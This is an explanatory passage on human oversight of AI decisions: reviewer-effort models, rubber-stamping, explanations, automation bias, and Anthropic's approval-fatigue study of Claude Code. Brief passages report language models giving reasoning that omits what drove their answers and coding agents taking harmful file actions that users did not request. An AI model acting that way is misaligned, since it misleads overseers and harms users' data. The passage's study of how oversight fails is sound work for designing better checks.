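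An officer who is too afraid to ever override the AI is in the same position as one who has no authority to do so. In the worked example, effort drops from 0.75 to 0.5, and the agency gets 0.725 instead of 0.80, even though its rules still give the officer the last word. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the software recommend the safe option less often and withhold recommendations when its prediction is uncertain. Legal liability also changes these costs. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) model how to divide liability between an AI's manufacturer and its user in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*.

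### When the AI is nearly always right

As *E* approaches 1, the threshold for *α* also approaches 1, so the AI should decide unless the officer's aims match the agency's perfectly. At *E* = 0.99, with *α* at 0.9 and *β* at 0.5, the agency gets about 0.99 if the AI decides and 0.945 if the officer does. An officer with authority still makes an effort of about 0.5, but nearly all of it goes into replacing the agency's favourite action with the officer's own.

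This conclusion depends on what happens in the remaining 1 per cent of cases. In the model, the AI detects when it has found nothing and produces no output, so the agency only misses an opportunity when the AI fails. Real software may flag an honest claimant with as much confidence as a fraudulent one. The officer then has to find the error among hundreds of correct outputs, and the agency has to give the officer an incentive to look for it.

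Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show how expensive it becomes to sustain a reviewer's effort by paying for accuracy. In their model the AI errs with probability *p*, and a reviewer who makes effort *e* catches the error with probability *q*(*e*). In the simplest version, *q*(*e*) = *e*, effort costs *e*²/2 and the agency pays *R* for each correct file. One more unit of effort raises the reviewer's expected pay by *Rp*, so the reviewer chooses *e* = *Rp*. Keeping effort at 0.5 requires a payment of 5 per correct file if the AI errs in 10 per cent of cases, 50 if it errs in 1 per cent, and 500 if it errs in 0.1 per cent. Other payment formulas can slow the increase, but Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on accuracy must grow without limit to sustain effort as errors become rarer.

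The proposed solution is to plant errors. If 5 per cent of files contain a deliberate mistake and the reviewer earns a bonus of 10 for correcting one, the reviewer's effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, however good the AI is. The expected cost of the bonuses is 0.25 a file. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. A benefits agency would also have to make sure that a planted flag never stopped a real payment, perhaps by reusing cases it had already corrected.

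Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the people overseeing AI are paid for accuracy. As keeping them vigilant becomes more expensive, a firm may rationally limit its use of AI, accept occasional failures with no oversight, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The last option is the "unreliable AI" of the Athey model.

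A firm can also redesign the job. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only a little easier. Suppose careful work always succeeds, passable work succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and the worker is paid only for success. To make careful work worthwhile for the worker, the firm must pay at least the difference in effort cost divided by 0.2, the difference in success rates. If AI cuts the effort cost of passable work from 1 to 0.4 and of careful work from 2 to 1.6, the difference grows from 1 to 1.2 and the pay needed rises from 5 to 6. The firm may then settle for a low-paid job that doesn't require careful work, even though AI has made both kinds of work easier.

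Leaving pay aside, a reviewer with better judgement than the AI may still not use that judgement. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that accepting the AI's recommendation can be rational when the gain in accuracy is too small to justify the effort of working out the case. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions, but this could also reward needless ones.

Human checking may disappear suddenly. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026), workers choose whether to do a task themselves, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Because their payoff changes linearly with the amount they delegate, they usually delegate everything or nothing. A tiny difference in checking ability can therefore change which option a worker chooses. Workers who are good at checking become more valuable to their employer, and some who are bad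 at it become less valuable than they were before AI. The number of reviewers can also be a poor measure of how carefully work is checked. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), which models academic peer review, finds that AI can draw in people who would otherwise have declined to review, while average effort falls.

All of these models take the reviewer's skill as given. *The Institutional Window* (2026) instead assumes that skill fades without practice, and calculates the share of cases people must handle themselves to maintain it. If people learn from the AI's failures as fast as they forget, the share is 1/(1 + *π*), where *π* is the AI's failure rate. That is 91 per cent of cases when the AI fails one time in ten and 99 per cent when it fails one time in a hundred. An agency that kept to these shares would save hardly any labour, so it would probably have to accept some loss of skill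 or maintain it through training.

### When claimants choose what to report

So far the case for the officer's authority has rested on the officer's effort. In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) offers a different reason to keep human discretion, which concerns the people who supply the information.

Suppose awards range from 0 to 1, and every claimant wants the largest possible award, whatever their real need. Each can report either "high need" or "low need". If software decides every claim and pays more for "high", everyone reports "high". If it makes the two reports equally attractive, claimants gain nothing by either lying or telling the truth, and may choose at random. Full automation can work very well if claimants cooperate, but it can't guarantee the agency a better result than ignoring the reports would.

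Now suppose the software decides half the claims, awarding 1 for "high" and 0 for "low", and an officer decides the other half according to what each report reveals. Claimants don't know which they will face. They will use both reports only if each brings the same average award, so the officer has to offset the software by awarding 1 for "low" and 0 for "high". A sensible officer would do that only if the people reporting "low" were the ones in high need. Everyone therefore reports the opposite of the truth, and the officer can infer each claimant's need exactly.

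No benefits agency could run such a scheme, since the software would refuse the neediest claimants half the time. But the distortion shrinks as automation increases. If the software decides 99 per cent of claims, its two awards need to differ by only about 0.01 to offset the officer's influence, and it can make better decisions by using the reports, which are now informative. For an agency worried about the worst case, the best share of automation can be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent but never reaches it.

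The benefit of human discretion may be small. In Iakovlev's health insurance example, the insurer's payoff is about 0.21 with no information from applicants, a guaranteed 0.23 with some human discretion, and 0.27 under full automation if applicants cooperate. In a variant, the guarantee rises only from 0.238 to 0.24. The result also assumes that applicants don't all send the same report, and it requires them to work out how a human would interpret what they send. Most importantly, the human must be free to overrule the software, because an officer who signs whatever it decides gives claimants no reason to report differently than they would under full automation.

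## Amplifying a person's judgement and passing a decision through

Two officers can have the same power over a flagged payment and use it very differently. One phones the claimant, learns that a suspicious deposit was a repaid loan, and releases the payment. Here the software amplifies the officer's judgement by picking out a claim that deserves a closer look, and the outcome then depends on the officer's reasons. The other officer signs every stop that the software proposes. This is a pass-through, because the officer formally issues a decision whose content the software has already determined. Both officers sign the same form, so the paperwork won't show whether an officer used judgement or passed the decision through.

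### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, compared thinking with physical work. A stoker shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal, though a medieval engineer might have insisted that no machine could give out more work than a man put in. Ashby thought intelligence could be amplified in the same way, because he saw problem-solving as selection. Producing possible answers is easy (a noisy vacuum tube can do it), and the hard part is picking the right one. A person can leave that selection to a device, as a gardener does by choosing a sieve to pick out stones.

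Ashby measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. Someone who knows two plumbers and decides to call Green makes a one-bit selection. That choice directs a larger selection when their secretary finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits.

By Ashby's measure, fraud software amplifies the judgement of whoever sets it up. An analyst who picks one of 16 possible thresholds makes a four-bit choice, which the software then uses to sort 10,000 claims. An officer who signs the results unread adds no selection and only passes the software's output on. The measure doesn't reflect the quality of a choice, so a bad threshold involves as much selection as a good one.

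In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a closer partnership between people and computers. In 1957 he had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs or converting other people's measurements. He admitted that he might not be typical. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. People would also handle the very unlikely situations that nobody had programmed for.

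Licklider contrasted this with "humanly extended machines", systems that their designers had tried and failed to automate fully, leaving people to do the remaining tasks. The people in such a system are there to help the machine. An officer who types in claim details and clicks "approve" has roughly that job.

Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He imagined an architect designing a house on a screen with a computer as "clerk". The computer calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Engelbart also tied a pencil to a brick to see how a worse tool would affect writing. It made writing slower and less precise, and he suspected that a civilisation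 with only such pencils would have developed different ideas.

Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier" and then accepted it on the condition that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person, tools, language, methods and training, while the person's native intelligence stays the same. That seems right, but it means good results from the system don't show how much the person contributed.

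### Tools that extend expertise and tools that replace it

The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson revive this contrast in discussing jobs in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026). They imagine two AI tools for aircraft maintenance. The Automator watches through a camera on the worker's hard hat and gives step-by-step instructions, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the job without a technician's expertise. The Assistant extends the expertise of a trained technician, who sends it photographs, diagnostic data and field notes. It asks further questions, then recommends tests and procedures.

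Acemoglu and colleagues argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, whereas a tool for collaboration can be useful even with many flaws, much as a stethoscope helps a doctor without replacing the doctor's expertise. Unlike a stethoscope, though, the Assistant recommends what to do. Its design makes it possible to amplify a technician's judgement, but whether that happens depends on working conditions. A technician with six aircraft waiting may carry out every recommended procedure without checking it, and the airline would then in effect have an Automator, with higher-paid workers carrying out its instructions.

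The paper's main concern is the value of expertise in the labour market. In a talk that the Hamilton Project summarises, Autor said the test is whether a technology makes human expertise more useful or less necessary. Joshua Gans, who co-wrote the model of decision authority with Athey and Bryan, objects in *wtf is pro worker ai* that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. A tool that gives more people a capability can lower the price of that capability, as mass education did with literacy, and few would call mass education bad for workers. He also doubts that anyone can reliably predict which kind of tool a new technology will be.

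Gans's objection matters less for override, because amplification there depends on whether the person's reasons affect the outcome, whatever happens to wages. A tool might greatly improve officers' judgement and still reduce their pay, because more people could do the job. An organisation might also pay someone well for signing whatever the machine produces.

### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term *quasi-automation* for a system that is fully automated except for a person who rubber-stamps its results. One of his cases is the police search of airline passengers, in which software scores passengers from their booking records and social media data. Officers can in theory ignore a high score, but Wagner argues that in practice they follow every lead, partly because the police use each search to check whether the software is working. Time is also short.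 Frontex, the EU's border agency, estimates that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

Facebook's content moderation in the 2010s is another case. Software chose which complaints reached a moderator, the moderator had a few seconds for each item, and another algorithm checked the answers for consistency. Wagner suspects that the company kept people in the system partly to give the impression of human agency. The evidence for these cases is uneven. The claim about border officers rests partly on conversations with people who knew the system, and much of the material on Facebook comes from press reports.

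Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. Several match the conditions for a usable override, such as enough time, information and authority. Heavy personal liability is a less obvious sign, because an organisation may be keeping the person there to bear it. Another is a job in which the person has to adapt to the system. The seventh sign, that the person very rarely disagrees with the machine, is a poor guide.

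Most of these signs describe working conditions. They are fairly easy to inspect but only suggest whether anyone's judgement matters. Four questions test that more directly:

1. Would the outcome change if the person judged differently?
2. Does the person add information or values?
3. Can the person give reasons for this case beyond "the system said so"?
4. Can someone undo the decision in time and at a bearable cost?

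### Would the outcome change?

If the outcome would be the same whatever the officer thought, the officer's judgement can't have produced it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have come regardless of the content, and proposes that every consequential choice should include a statement of what would have reversed it. He was writing about AI agents that produce software, but an officer could do the same: "I stopped this payment because the £4,000 deposit looks like undeclared earnings. I would release it if the bank confirmed a repaid loan." Anyone can then ask the bank. If it confirms the loan and the officer still won't release the payment, the stated reason was incomplete or just for show.

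The officer's judgement must depend on the facts, which it does not when an officer signs everything. The outcome must also depend on the officer's judgement, which it does not for Wagner's border police.

An officer who tosses a coin over every flag easily passes this test. Half the outcomes change, and a different toss would have changed them differently, but the officer exercises no judgement. Now suppose an officer studies a file, finds strong evidence of fraud and stops the payment, unaware that the "release" button is broken. The outcome could not have been different, yet it seems unfair to call the officer a "rubber stamp", because the officer did exercise judgement. The agency still has a pass-through, which it will discover the first time the officer tries to release a payment.

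### Does the person add information or values?

An officer who phones a claimant may learn something that was not in the software's data. The officer can also contribute by reading the same evidence independently, for example by correctly reading a blurred payslip that the scanner misread. The officer also applies values when weighing harms. If the software estimates a 60 per cent risk of fraud for two claimants, one with savings and one a week from eviction, the officer may reasonably want more evidence before stopping the second claimant's payment. Licklider gave people this role when he had them choose the criteria and evaluate the results.

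But a person's judgement can also make a decision worse. In Virginia, judges sentencing people for nonviolent felonies received a recommendation derived from a risk score. Lumbroso recounts a 2024 study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, which found that at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than they gave White defendants. The judges were plainly adding something, but the records of individual cases couldn't show what it was, because the rules required no written reason for choosing between diversion and an ordinary sentence within the guidelines.

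An officer also needs some authority for the values they apply. An officer who thinks benefit fraud is trivial, and so releases everything, is replacing the agency's weighing of harms with their own. Amplification therefore requires a contribution from the officer, but that contribution is little evidence that the decision is good. Somebody has to know the officer's reasons to judge whether it is.

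### Can the person give reasons for this case?

A claimant who hears only that "the system flagged you" has nothing to dispute, but one who hears that the reason was a £4,000 deposit can produce the loan agreement to explain it. Courts sometimes require judges to give specific reasons too. Lumbroso cites a 1980 case in which New Jersey's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the trial judge had not explained how he reached the sum he awarded.

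A system's output is sometimes a good reason for a decision. Doctors rely on blood tests that they couldn't carry out themselves, but a good doctor can explain why a test deserves trust for a particular patient, for example because the laboratory rarely makes mistakes, the sample was fresh and the result fits the symptoms. An officer could likewise explain that flags of this type have been right 95 times in 100 and that the bank record belongs to this claimant. This explanation is less detailed than a full account of the case, but it is specific to the case and someone else can check it.

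People can produce reasons on demand. Lumbroso warns that when people explain a decision after making it, to an audience whose expectations they know, they may only be rationalising it. It therefore helps to have officers write down their reasons before they learn what the manager or the appeal panel thinks. Some experts also notice things they struggle to put into words. They may find it easier to name the evidence that would change their mind than to give a complete argument.

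### Explanations and true causes

An officer can't give much of a reason for following a flag without knowing the basis for it, and three barriers may keep the officer from learning it.

The first is secrecy. An agency may withhold how its model works to stop fraudsters gaming it, and a vendor may want to protect its product. Wagner notes that Facebook's users could not know whether a complaint would reach a human. Disclosure solves this, and it can be made in confidence to an auditor if necessary.

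Lack of expertise is a separate barrier, because full documentation is useless to an officer who can't understand it. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review from the research lab of France's data protection authority, says an officer must first understand an output and then evaluate whether it is right. Understanding a score, for instance, requires knowing its scale and which values are critical. Training helps a good deal with understanding and somewhat less with evaluation.

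The last barrier is the model's complexity. A machine learning model may combine thousands of numbers in a way that even its developer can't explain in terms a person could follow. Barot points out that checking a bare score would usually mean redoing the calculation that produced it. An officer can do little with a score of 73, but can take a minute to check a specific reason such as "the claimant's March income appears twice".

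A *counterfactual explanation*, which names a change to the input that would have changed the output, partly overcomes all three barriers. Suppose the software gives every claim 10 points, adds 30 for a large unexplained deposit and 25 for a recent change of address, and flags any claim that scores 60 or more. A claim with both features scores 65. The agency can truthfully tell the claimant, "Without the deposit, the system would not have flagged your claim," since the score would have been 35. The claimant can then check the deposit, and the agency has revealed very little of its formula.

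It would be equally true to say that without the change of address, the score would have been 40 and there would have been no flag. The agency can pick whichever explanation suits it. Neither one settles whether moving house should count towards suspicion of fraud, and a real fraudster could learn from the first to split deposits into smaller ones. So even where the law gives people a right to an explanation, a true one can leave out most of what matters. It also explains only the flag, and the officer needs a separate reason for acting on it.

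Anyone can confirm that the explanation is correct for this small formula, but an explanation of a complex model's output may sound plausible and still miss the real cause. Barot describes a 2024 study in which Jin and colleagues tested a model that diagnosed patients from medical images. Its diagnoses were highly accurate, sometimes more so than physicians', but it often misread the image and gave flawed reasoning for a correct answer. A doctor who checked the reasoning might reject a correct diagnosis. Turpin and colleagues (2023), whom Lumbroso cites, found that a language model's stated reasoning can omit the features that drove its answer.

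The way to find a cause is to change something and see what happens. If an explanation attributes a score to the deposit, but deleting the deposit leaves the score unchanged, the explanation is wrong. Lumbroso builds a test for AI agents on this idea. A reader sees only the agent's record of its decision and predicts whether some change to the task would flip the choice. The same model then runs afresh on the original task, once with the change and once without it. A wrong prediction shows that the record needs investigating, but doesn't prove it false, because the model may be erratic. Nobody can erase an officer's memory of a case and have them decide it again, but an agency could give officers pairs of similar files that differ in one fact.

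Untested explanations can do harm because people find them persuasive. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, also reported by Lumbroso, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Later work suggests that explanations help more when they give the reader something to check, such as a source.

### Can someone undo the decision?

When software stops a payment before an officer reviews it, the officer's judgement matters only as far as the stop can be undone. In other cases, the person may have no time to intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) goes through the timings of the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. The driver was entitled to override the system throughout the journey, but the car gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the driver took the wheel with 0.02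 seconds left.

In an office the obstacles build up more slowly, and the most obvious is elapsed time. If an officer restores a wrongly stopped payment the same evening, the claimant may never notice, but after two months the claimant may have lost their home. Connecting a harm with the decision that caused it also takes time. Lumbroso describes a software option for freeing up disk space that could cause seemingly unrelated crashes, and one user needed "a couple of days" to trace the failure. A claimant whose letter went to an old address could easily need longer.

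Copied data is another obstacle. Suppose the agency shares its fraud marker with three other bodies, and each passes it on to three more. There are now 13 records to correct, including the agency's own, and deleting the original leaves the other 12 in place. Unless someone logged each transfer, the agency may not know where the copies are.

Other people may also have based later decisions on the first one. A housing office that saw the marker may have refused the claimant a flat. A different official is responsible for that refusal, and it has its own appeal deadline, so it still stands when the benefits agency admits its mistake. If the agency trains its next model on past stops, the error may raise the scores of similar claimants whom no officer has met.

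Finally, back payment replaces the missing benefit, but it doesn't undo the bank charges, eviction or months of worry that a person has already suffered. People learned this under Australia's Robodebt scheme when they got back money they had never owed.

Reversibility is a weak test of amplification because it doesn't show whose judgement produced a decision. A surgeon can't put back an organ after removing it, but the decision to remove it still involved the surgeon's judgement, while an entirely automatic refusal may be very easy to reverse. Reversibility does affect when a person needs to review a decision. If a mistake is easy to undo, a review the next day may be enough, but if it isn't, the reviewer has to see the case before anything happens. Even when decisions are easy to reverse, officers may check less carefully if they expect the appeal panel to catch their mistakes, and the claimant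 then has to do the work of appealing.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Organisations often measure oversight by how often reviewers agree with the machine, because both answers are already on file. This figure is not very informative. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 two-way decisions, such as "pay" or "stop", and gets 30 wrong. Two reviewers each check all 1,000 and override 30. With only two options, overriding a wrong output corrects it, while overriding a right one creates an error.

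| | First reviewer | Second reviewer | No reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the machine | 97% | 97% | – |
| Machine errors caught | 27 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Right outputs overridden | 3 of 970 | 29 of 970 | 0 of 970 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 3.3% | 0% |
| False override rate | 0.3% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Errors left | 3 + 3 = 6 | 29 + 29 = 58 | 30 |

The first reviewer removes four-fifths of the errors, and the second nearly doubles them. Someone who overrode 30 files at random would catch 0.9 errors on average, so the second reviewer does about as well as chance.

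The *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the *false override rate*, *f*, is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer overrides. If the machine errs with probability *p*, the reviewer disagrees with it in a share *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f* of cases. Many combinations of *c* and *f* give the same total, which is why one agreement rate can describe such different people. The share of decisions that end up wrong is *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the reviewer improves on the machine only when

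*c*/*f* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

With 30 errors in 1,000, *c* has to be more than about 32 times *f*. The ratio of *c* to *f* is 291 for the first reviewer and 1.1 for the second. The required ratio rises as the machine improves. If the machine made only one error in 1,000, the ratio would have to exceed 999, and the first reviewer, with the same two rates, would leave about 3.2 errors, compared with one for the machine alone.

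Wagner's seventh sign is that a person only very rarely disagrees with the machine, which he considers "highly likely" to mean they have too little agency. Both reviewers disagree in 3 per cent of cases, so this sign can't be used to distinguish the good one from the bad one. It works better when the machine is known to be poor. If a machine errs in 20 per cent of cases and the reviewer overrides it in 1 per cent, the reviewer catches at most 5 per cent of the errors, even if every override is correct.

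Finding *c* and *f* requires knowing the right answers for at least a sample of files. The easiest place to start is with the overrides. An auditor who rechecks each reviewer's 30 overrides will find that the first reviewer was right in 27 of them and the second in one. This check doesn't cover the errors that the reviewers let through. In a random sample of 100 files on which the reviewer agreed with the machine, the auditor would find about three errors for the second reviewer but on average only 0.3 for the first, so measuring a good reviewer's misses takes a much larger sample or planted errors.

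### Three hard cases

An expert who agrees with the machine 99 times in 100 may be a rubber stamp or may be working with a good machine. To tell which, we need to know what the expert would do with a wrong output. One way to find out is to have the expert record a view before seeing the machine's. Barot favours arrangements of this kind, including one in which the person and the AI decide separately and a third party settles any disagreement. Agreement then means that two separate judgements coincided. Barot adds, however, that people who have already decided may find it hard to change their minds. The expert also has to work through every file in full, which gives up most of the time the machine was supposed to save, but recording a view first on a random sample of files would probably be enough.

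Some reviewers understand a decision but can't stop it. A border officer may recognise a passenger as a harmless commuter and still have to carry out the search. The officer's reasons have no effect on that decision, but they can improve later ones, and Wagner notes that some police officers help to adjust the software afterwards. An auditor who interviews such an officer will hear an informed account of the case and may mistake it for evidence of control. The employer should at least let the officer record a disagreement, and shouldn't ask for a signature that implies consent.

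The opposite case is a person who can stop the decision but can't understand it, like a train passenger with access to the emergency brake. That can be valuable if the failure is visible from outside and stopping is safe. A passenger who sees smoke doesn't need to know how the engine works. But a wrong fraud flag looks just like a right one, so an officer who can't evaluate it will catch errors at about the rate of the second reviewer. Stopping the software isn't safe either, because the claimant still either gets the money or doesn't.

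Chiodo and colleagues adopt Sterz and colleagues' account of effective oversight, which requires both understanding and the power to intervene, so the last two reviewers both fail. It may be possible to pair someone who understands the case with someone who can act on it, if they can reach each other before the decision takes effect.

### Human queries and the explainability trade-off

Chiodo and colleagues classify these arrangements by borrowing the *oracle machine* from the theory of computation. This is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and carry on with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question counts as a *real query* only if different answers can lead to different results. The person may also be able to halt the program, but halting it with no output doesn't count as a different result. This gives three setups, which they illustrate with a route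 planner for a driver:

| Setup | Real queries | Route planner | Benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver accepts or rejects a single route | The officer can halt the software but not change its result |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The driver picks one of several routes | The officer chooses "pay", "ask for documents" or "stop" |
| Involved interaction | More than one, perhaps without limit | The driver helps to settle times, stops and type of route along the way | The officer corrects a misread payslip, asks for a new score and then decides what to check next |

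The boundaries depend on details. When an officer rejects a proposed stop on a payment, that is an endpoint action if the payment then goes out, because the result is different, and trivial monitoring if the rejection only closes the file. A fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions looks like an involved interaction, although the program could in principle offer all 2²⁰ combinations of answers as one menu at the end. In Ashby's terms both are 20-bit selections, but in practice a driver can answer 20 questions and can't read a menu of more than a million routes.

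The type of setup also limits how much influence a person can have, but their actual influence may be smaller. The German company SCHUFA sold credit scores to banks, where an employee formally decided on each loan. According to Barot, employees never contested the score, and in 2023 the EU's highest court treated the scoring as a fully automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues describe this arrangement as an endpoint action that had reverted to trivial monitoring.

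They prefer involved interaction where it is feasible, because each question reveals something about what the program is doing at that point, which turns one large black box into a chain of smaller ones. But a longer chain makes it harder to establish which answer or computation led to a bad result. They conclude that there is an unavoidable trade-off between making a setup easy to explain and making legal responsibility easy to attribute.

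Calling the trade-off "unavoidable" is probably too strong, because the mathematics only defines the setups and the trade-off itself rests on an informal argument about tracing causes. If the software keeps a full log and behaves the same way each time, an investigator can rerun a 20-question exchange with one answer changed, and testing every answer this way takes only 20 reruns. This breaks down when answers matter in combination, since there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all, or when changing an early answer would have changed the person's later ones. The trade-off is therefore likely to matter in long exchanges with interdependent answers, and much less in short ones with good records.

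Clear attribution can also be wrong. After an endpoint action, it is easy to name the officer who clicked "stop", even if the analyst's threshold did more to determine the result. Chiodo and colleagues similarly warn against scapegoating whoever happened to be in the loop.

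## Whether reviewers notice the machine's errors

An officer with enough time, the right documents and a working "release" button can still fail to notice that a flag is wrong. Automation bias and complacency make this more likely. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, even against other evidence, as when an officer stops a payment although the bank record on the screen explains the deposit. *Complacency* is a drop in monitoring once a machine has worked well for a while, as when an officer no longer opens bank records. Low effort is a choice in the economic models, but people also miss errors when they are trying to find them.

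### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the work left to people more difficult. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Operators keep their skill by running the process themselves, and reliable automation removes that practice. When the system fails, something unusual is probably happening, so an operator who may be out of practice has to handle a situation that requires more skill than usual.

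Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Bainbridge also argued that if an organisation installed a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging which of the computer's decisions to accept, however attentive they are. She called this an "impossible task". That seems right where the person and the machine have the same data, but less so where an officer can phone the claimant.

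The loss of skill may take years to show, because the first people to monitor an automated plant have often run it by hand. Later operators can't be expected to have the same skills. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She based her argument on industrial experience and earlier studies, and later researchers had to measure the size of these effects.

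### Errors in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) made an early measurement by comparing people flying a simulator with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each dealt with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were.

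Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They reported trying just as hard as the students without it.

The students with the aid did better overall, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said the results should set off "alarm bells". The aided students gave about 89 correct responses, compared with 84 for the others. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would stop being worthwhile if it failed on more than about a fifth of events, or sooner if it failed on the most dangerous ones.

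### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Programmers who use AI agents now make this kind of check many times a day. Anthropic's Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. After many such requests, people may stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as *approval fatigue*.

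Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well approval requests protect users. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked it. Anthropic put the same commands through *auto mode*, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent.

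Anthropic also gives the number of commands on which the tester and the check disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. The testers would have added almost nothing, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through.

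Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The decline may be due to fatigue, but it may also arise because testers who click without reading are more likely to reach 50 requests. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because more than four-fifths of testers missed the command even when it came early.

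The study is limited because the testers worked in a test environment with no projects of their own to lose, and one planted command per person covers few of the ways an agent can do harm. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it gives no figure for how often the testers or the check blocked safe commands in this study, so their false override rates can't be compared. A programmer protecting their own company's database would probably catch more than 13.6 per cent of harmful commands, but would need a catch rate more than six times that to match the check.

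Anthropic's records of real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These records are weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their own mode and those who prefer manual approval may work on riskier systems.

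In ordinary use, people reject 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. Most commands are safe, so the low rejection rate doesn't prove that people are careless. They may also reject a plan simply because they want a different design. But the contrast suggests that users are willing to disagree with the machine when they can understand what it proposes.

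Permission requests are often hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command rather than its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Developers who treat repeated approval as a sign of trust may therefore be mistaken.

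### Doctors and a failing heart-sound AI

In the coding study, each tester had to spot one dangerous command among many safe ones. Reviewers can also miss errors when they are common. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but set its advice to be right 90 per cent of the time in the first block of ten sounds, then 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. In the last block, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

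The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. At first they did worse than the AI alone. Later they did better than the AI but worse than people judging without it. Half of the participants answered once before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not decline significantly. The participants could still hear the difference between the sounds, but some gave up correct answers because of the AI's.

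Since the AI was always wrong in the last block, 58 per cent was also the share of its errors that participants caught there. With only two possible answers, a user who noticed that the AI was always wrong could get every question right by picking the opposite answer. Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

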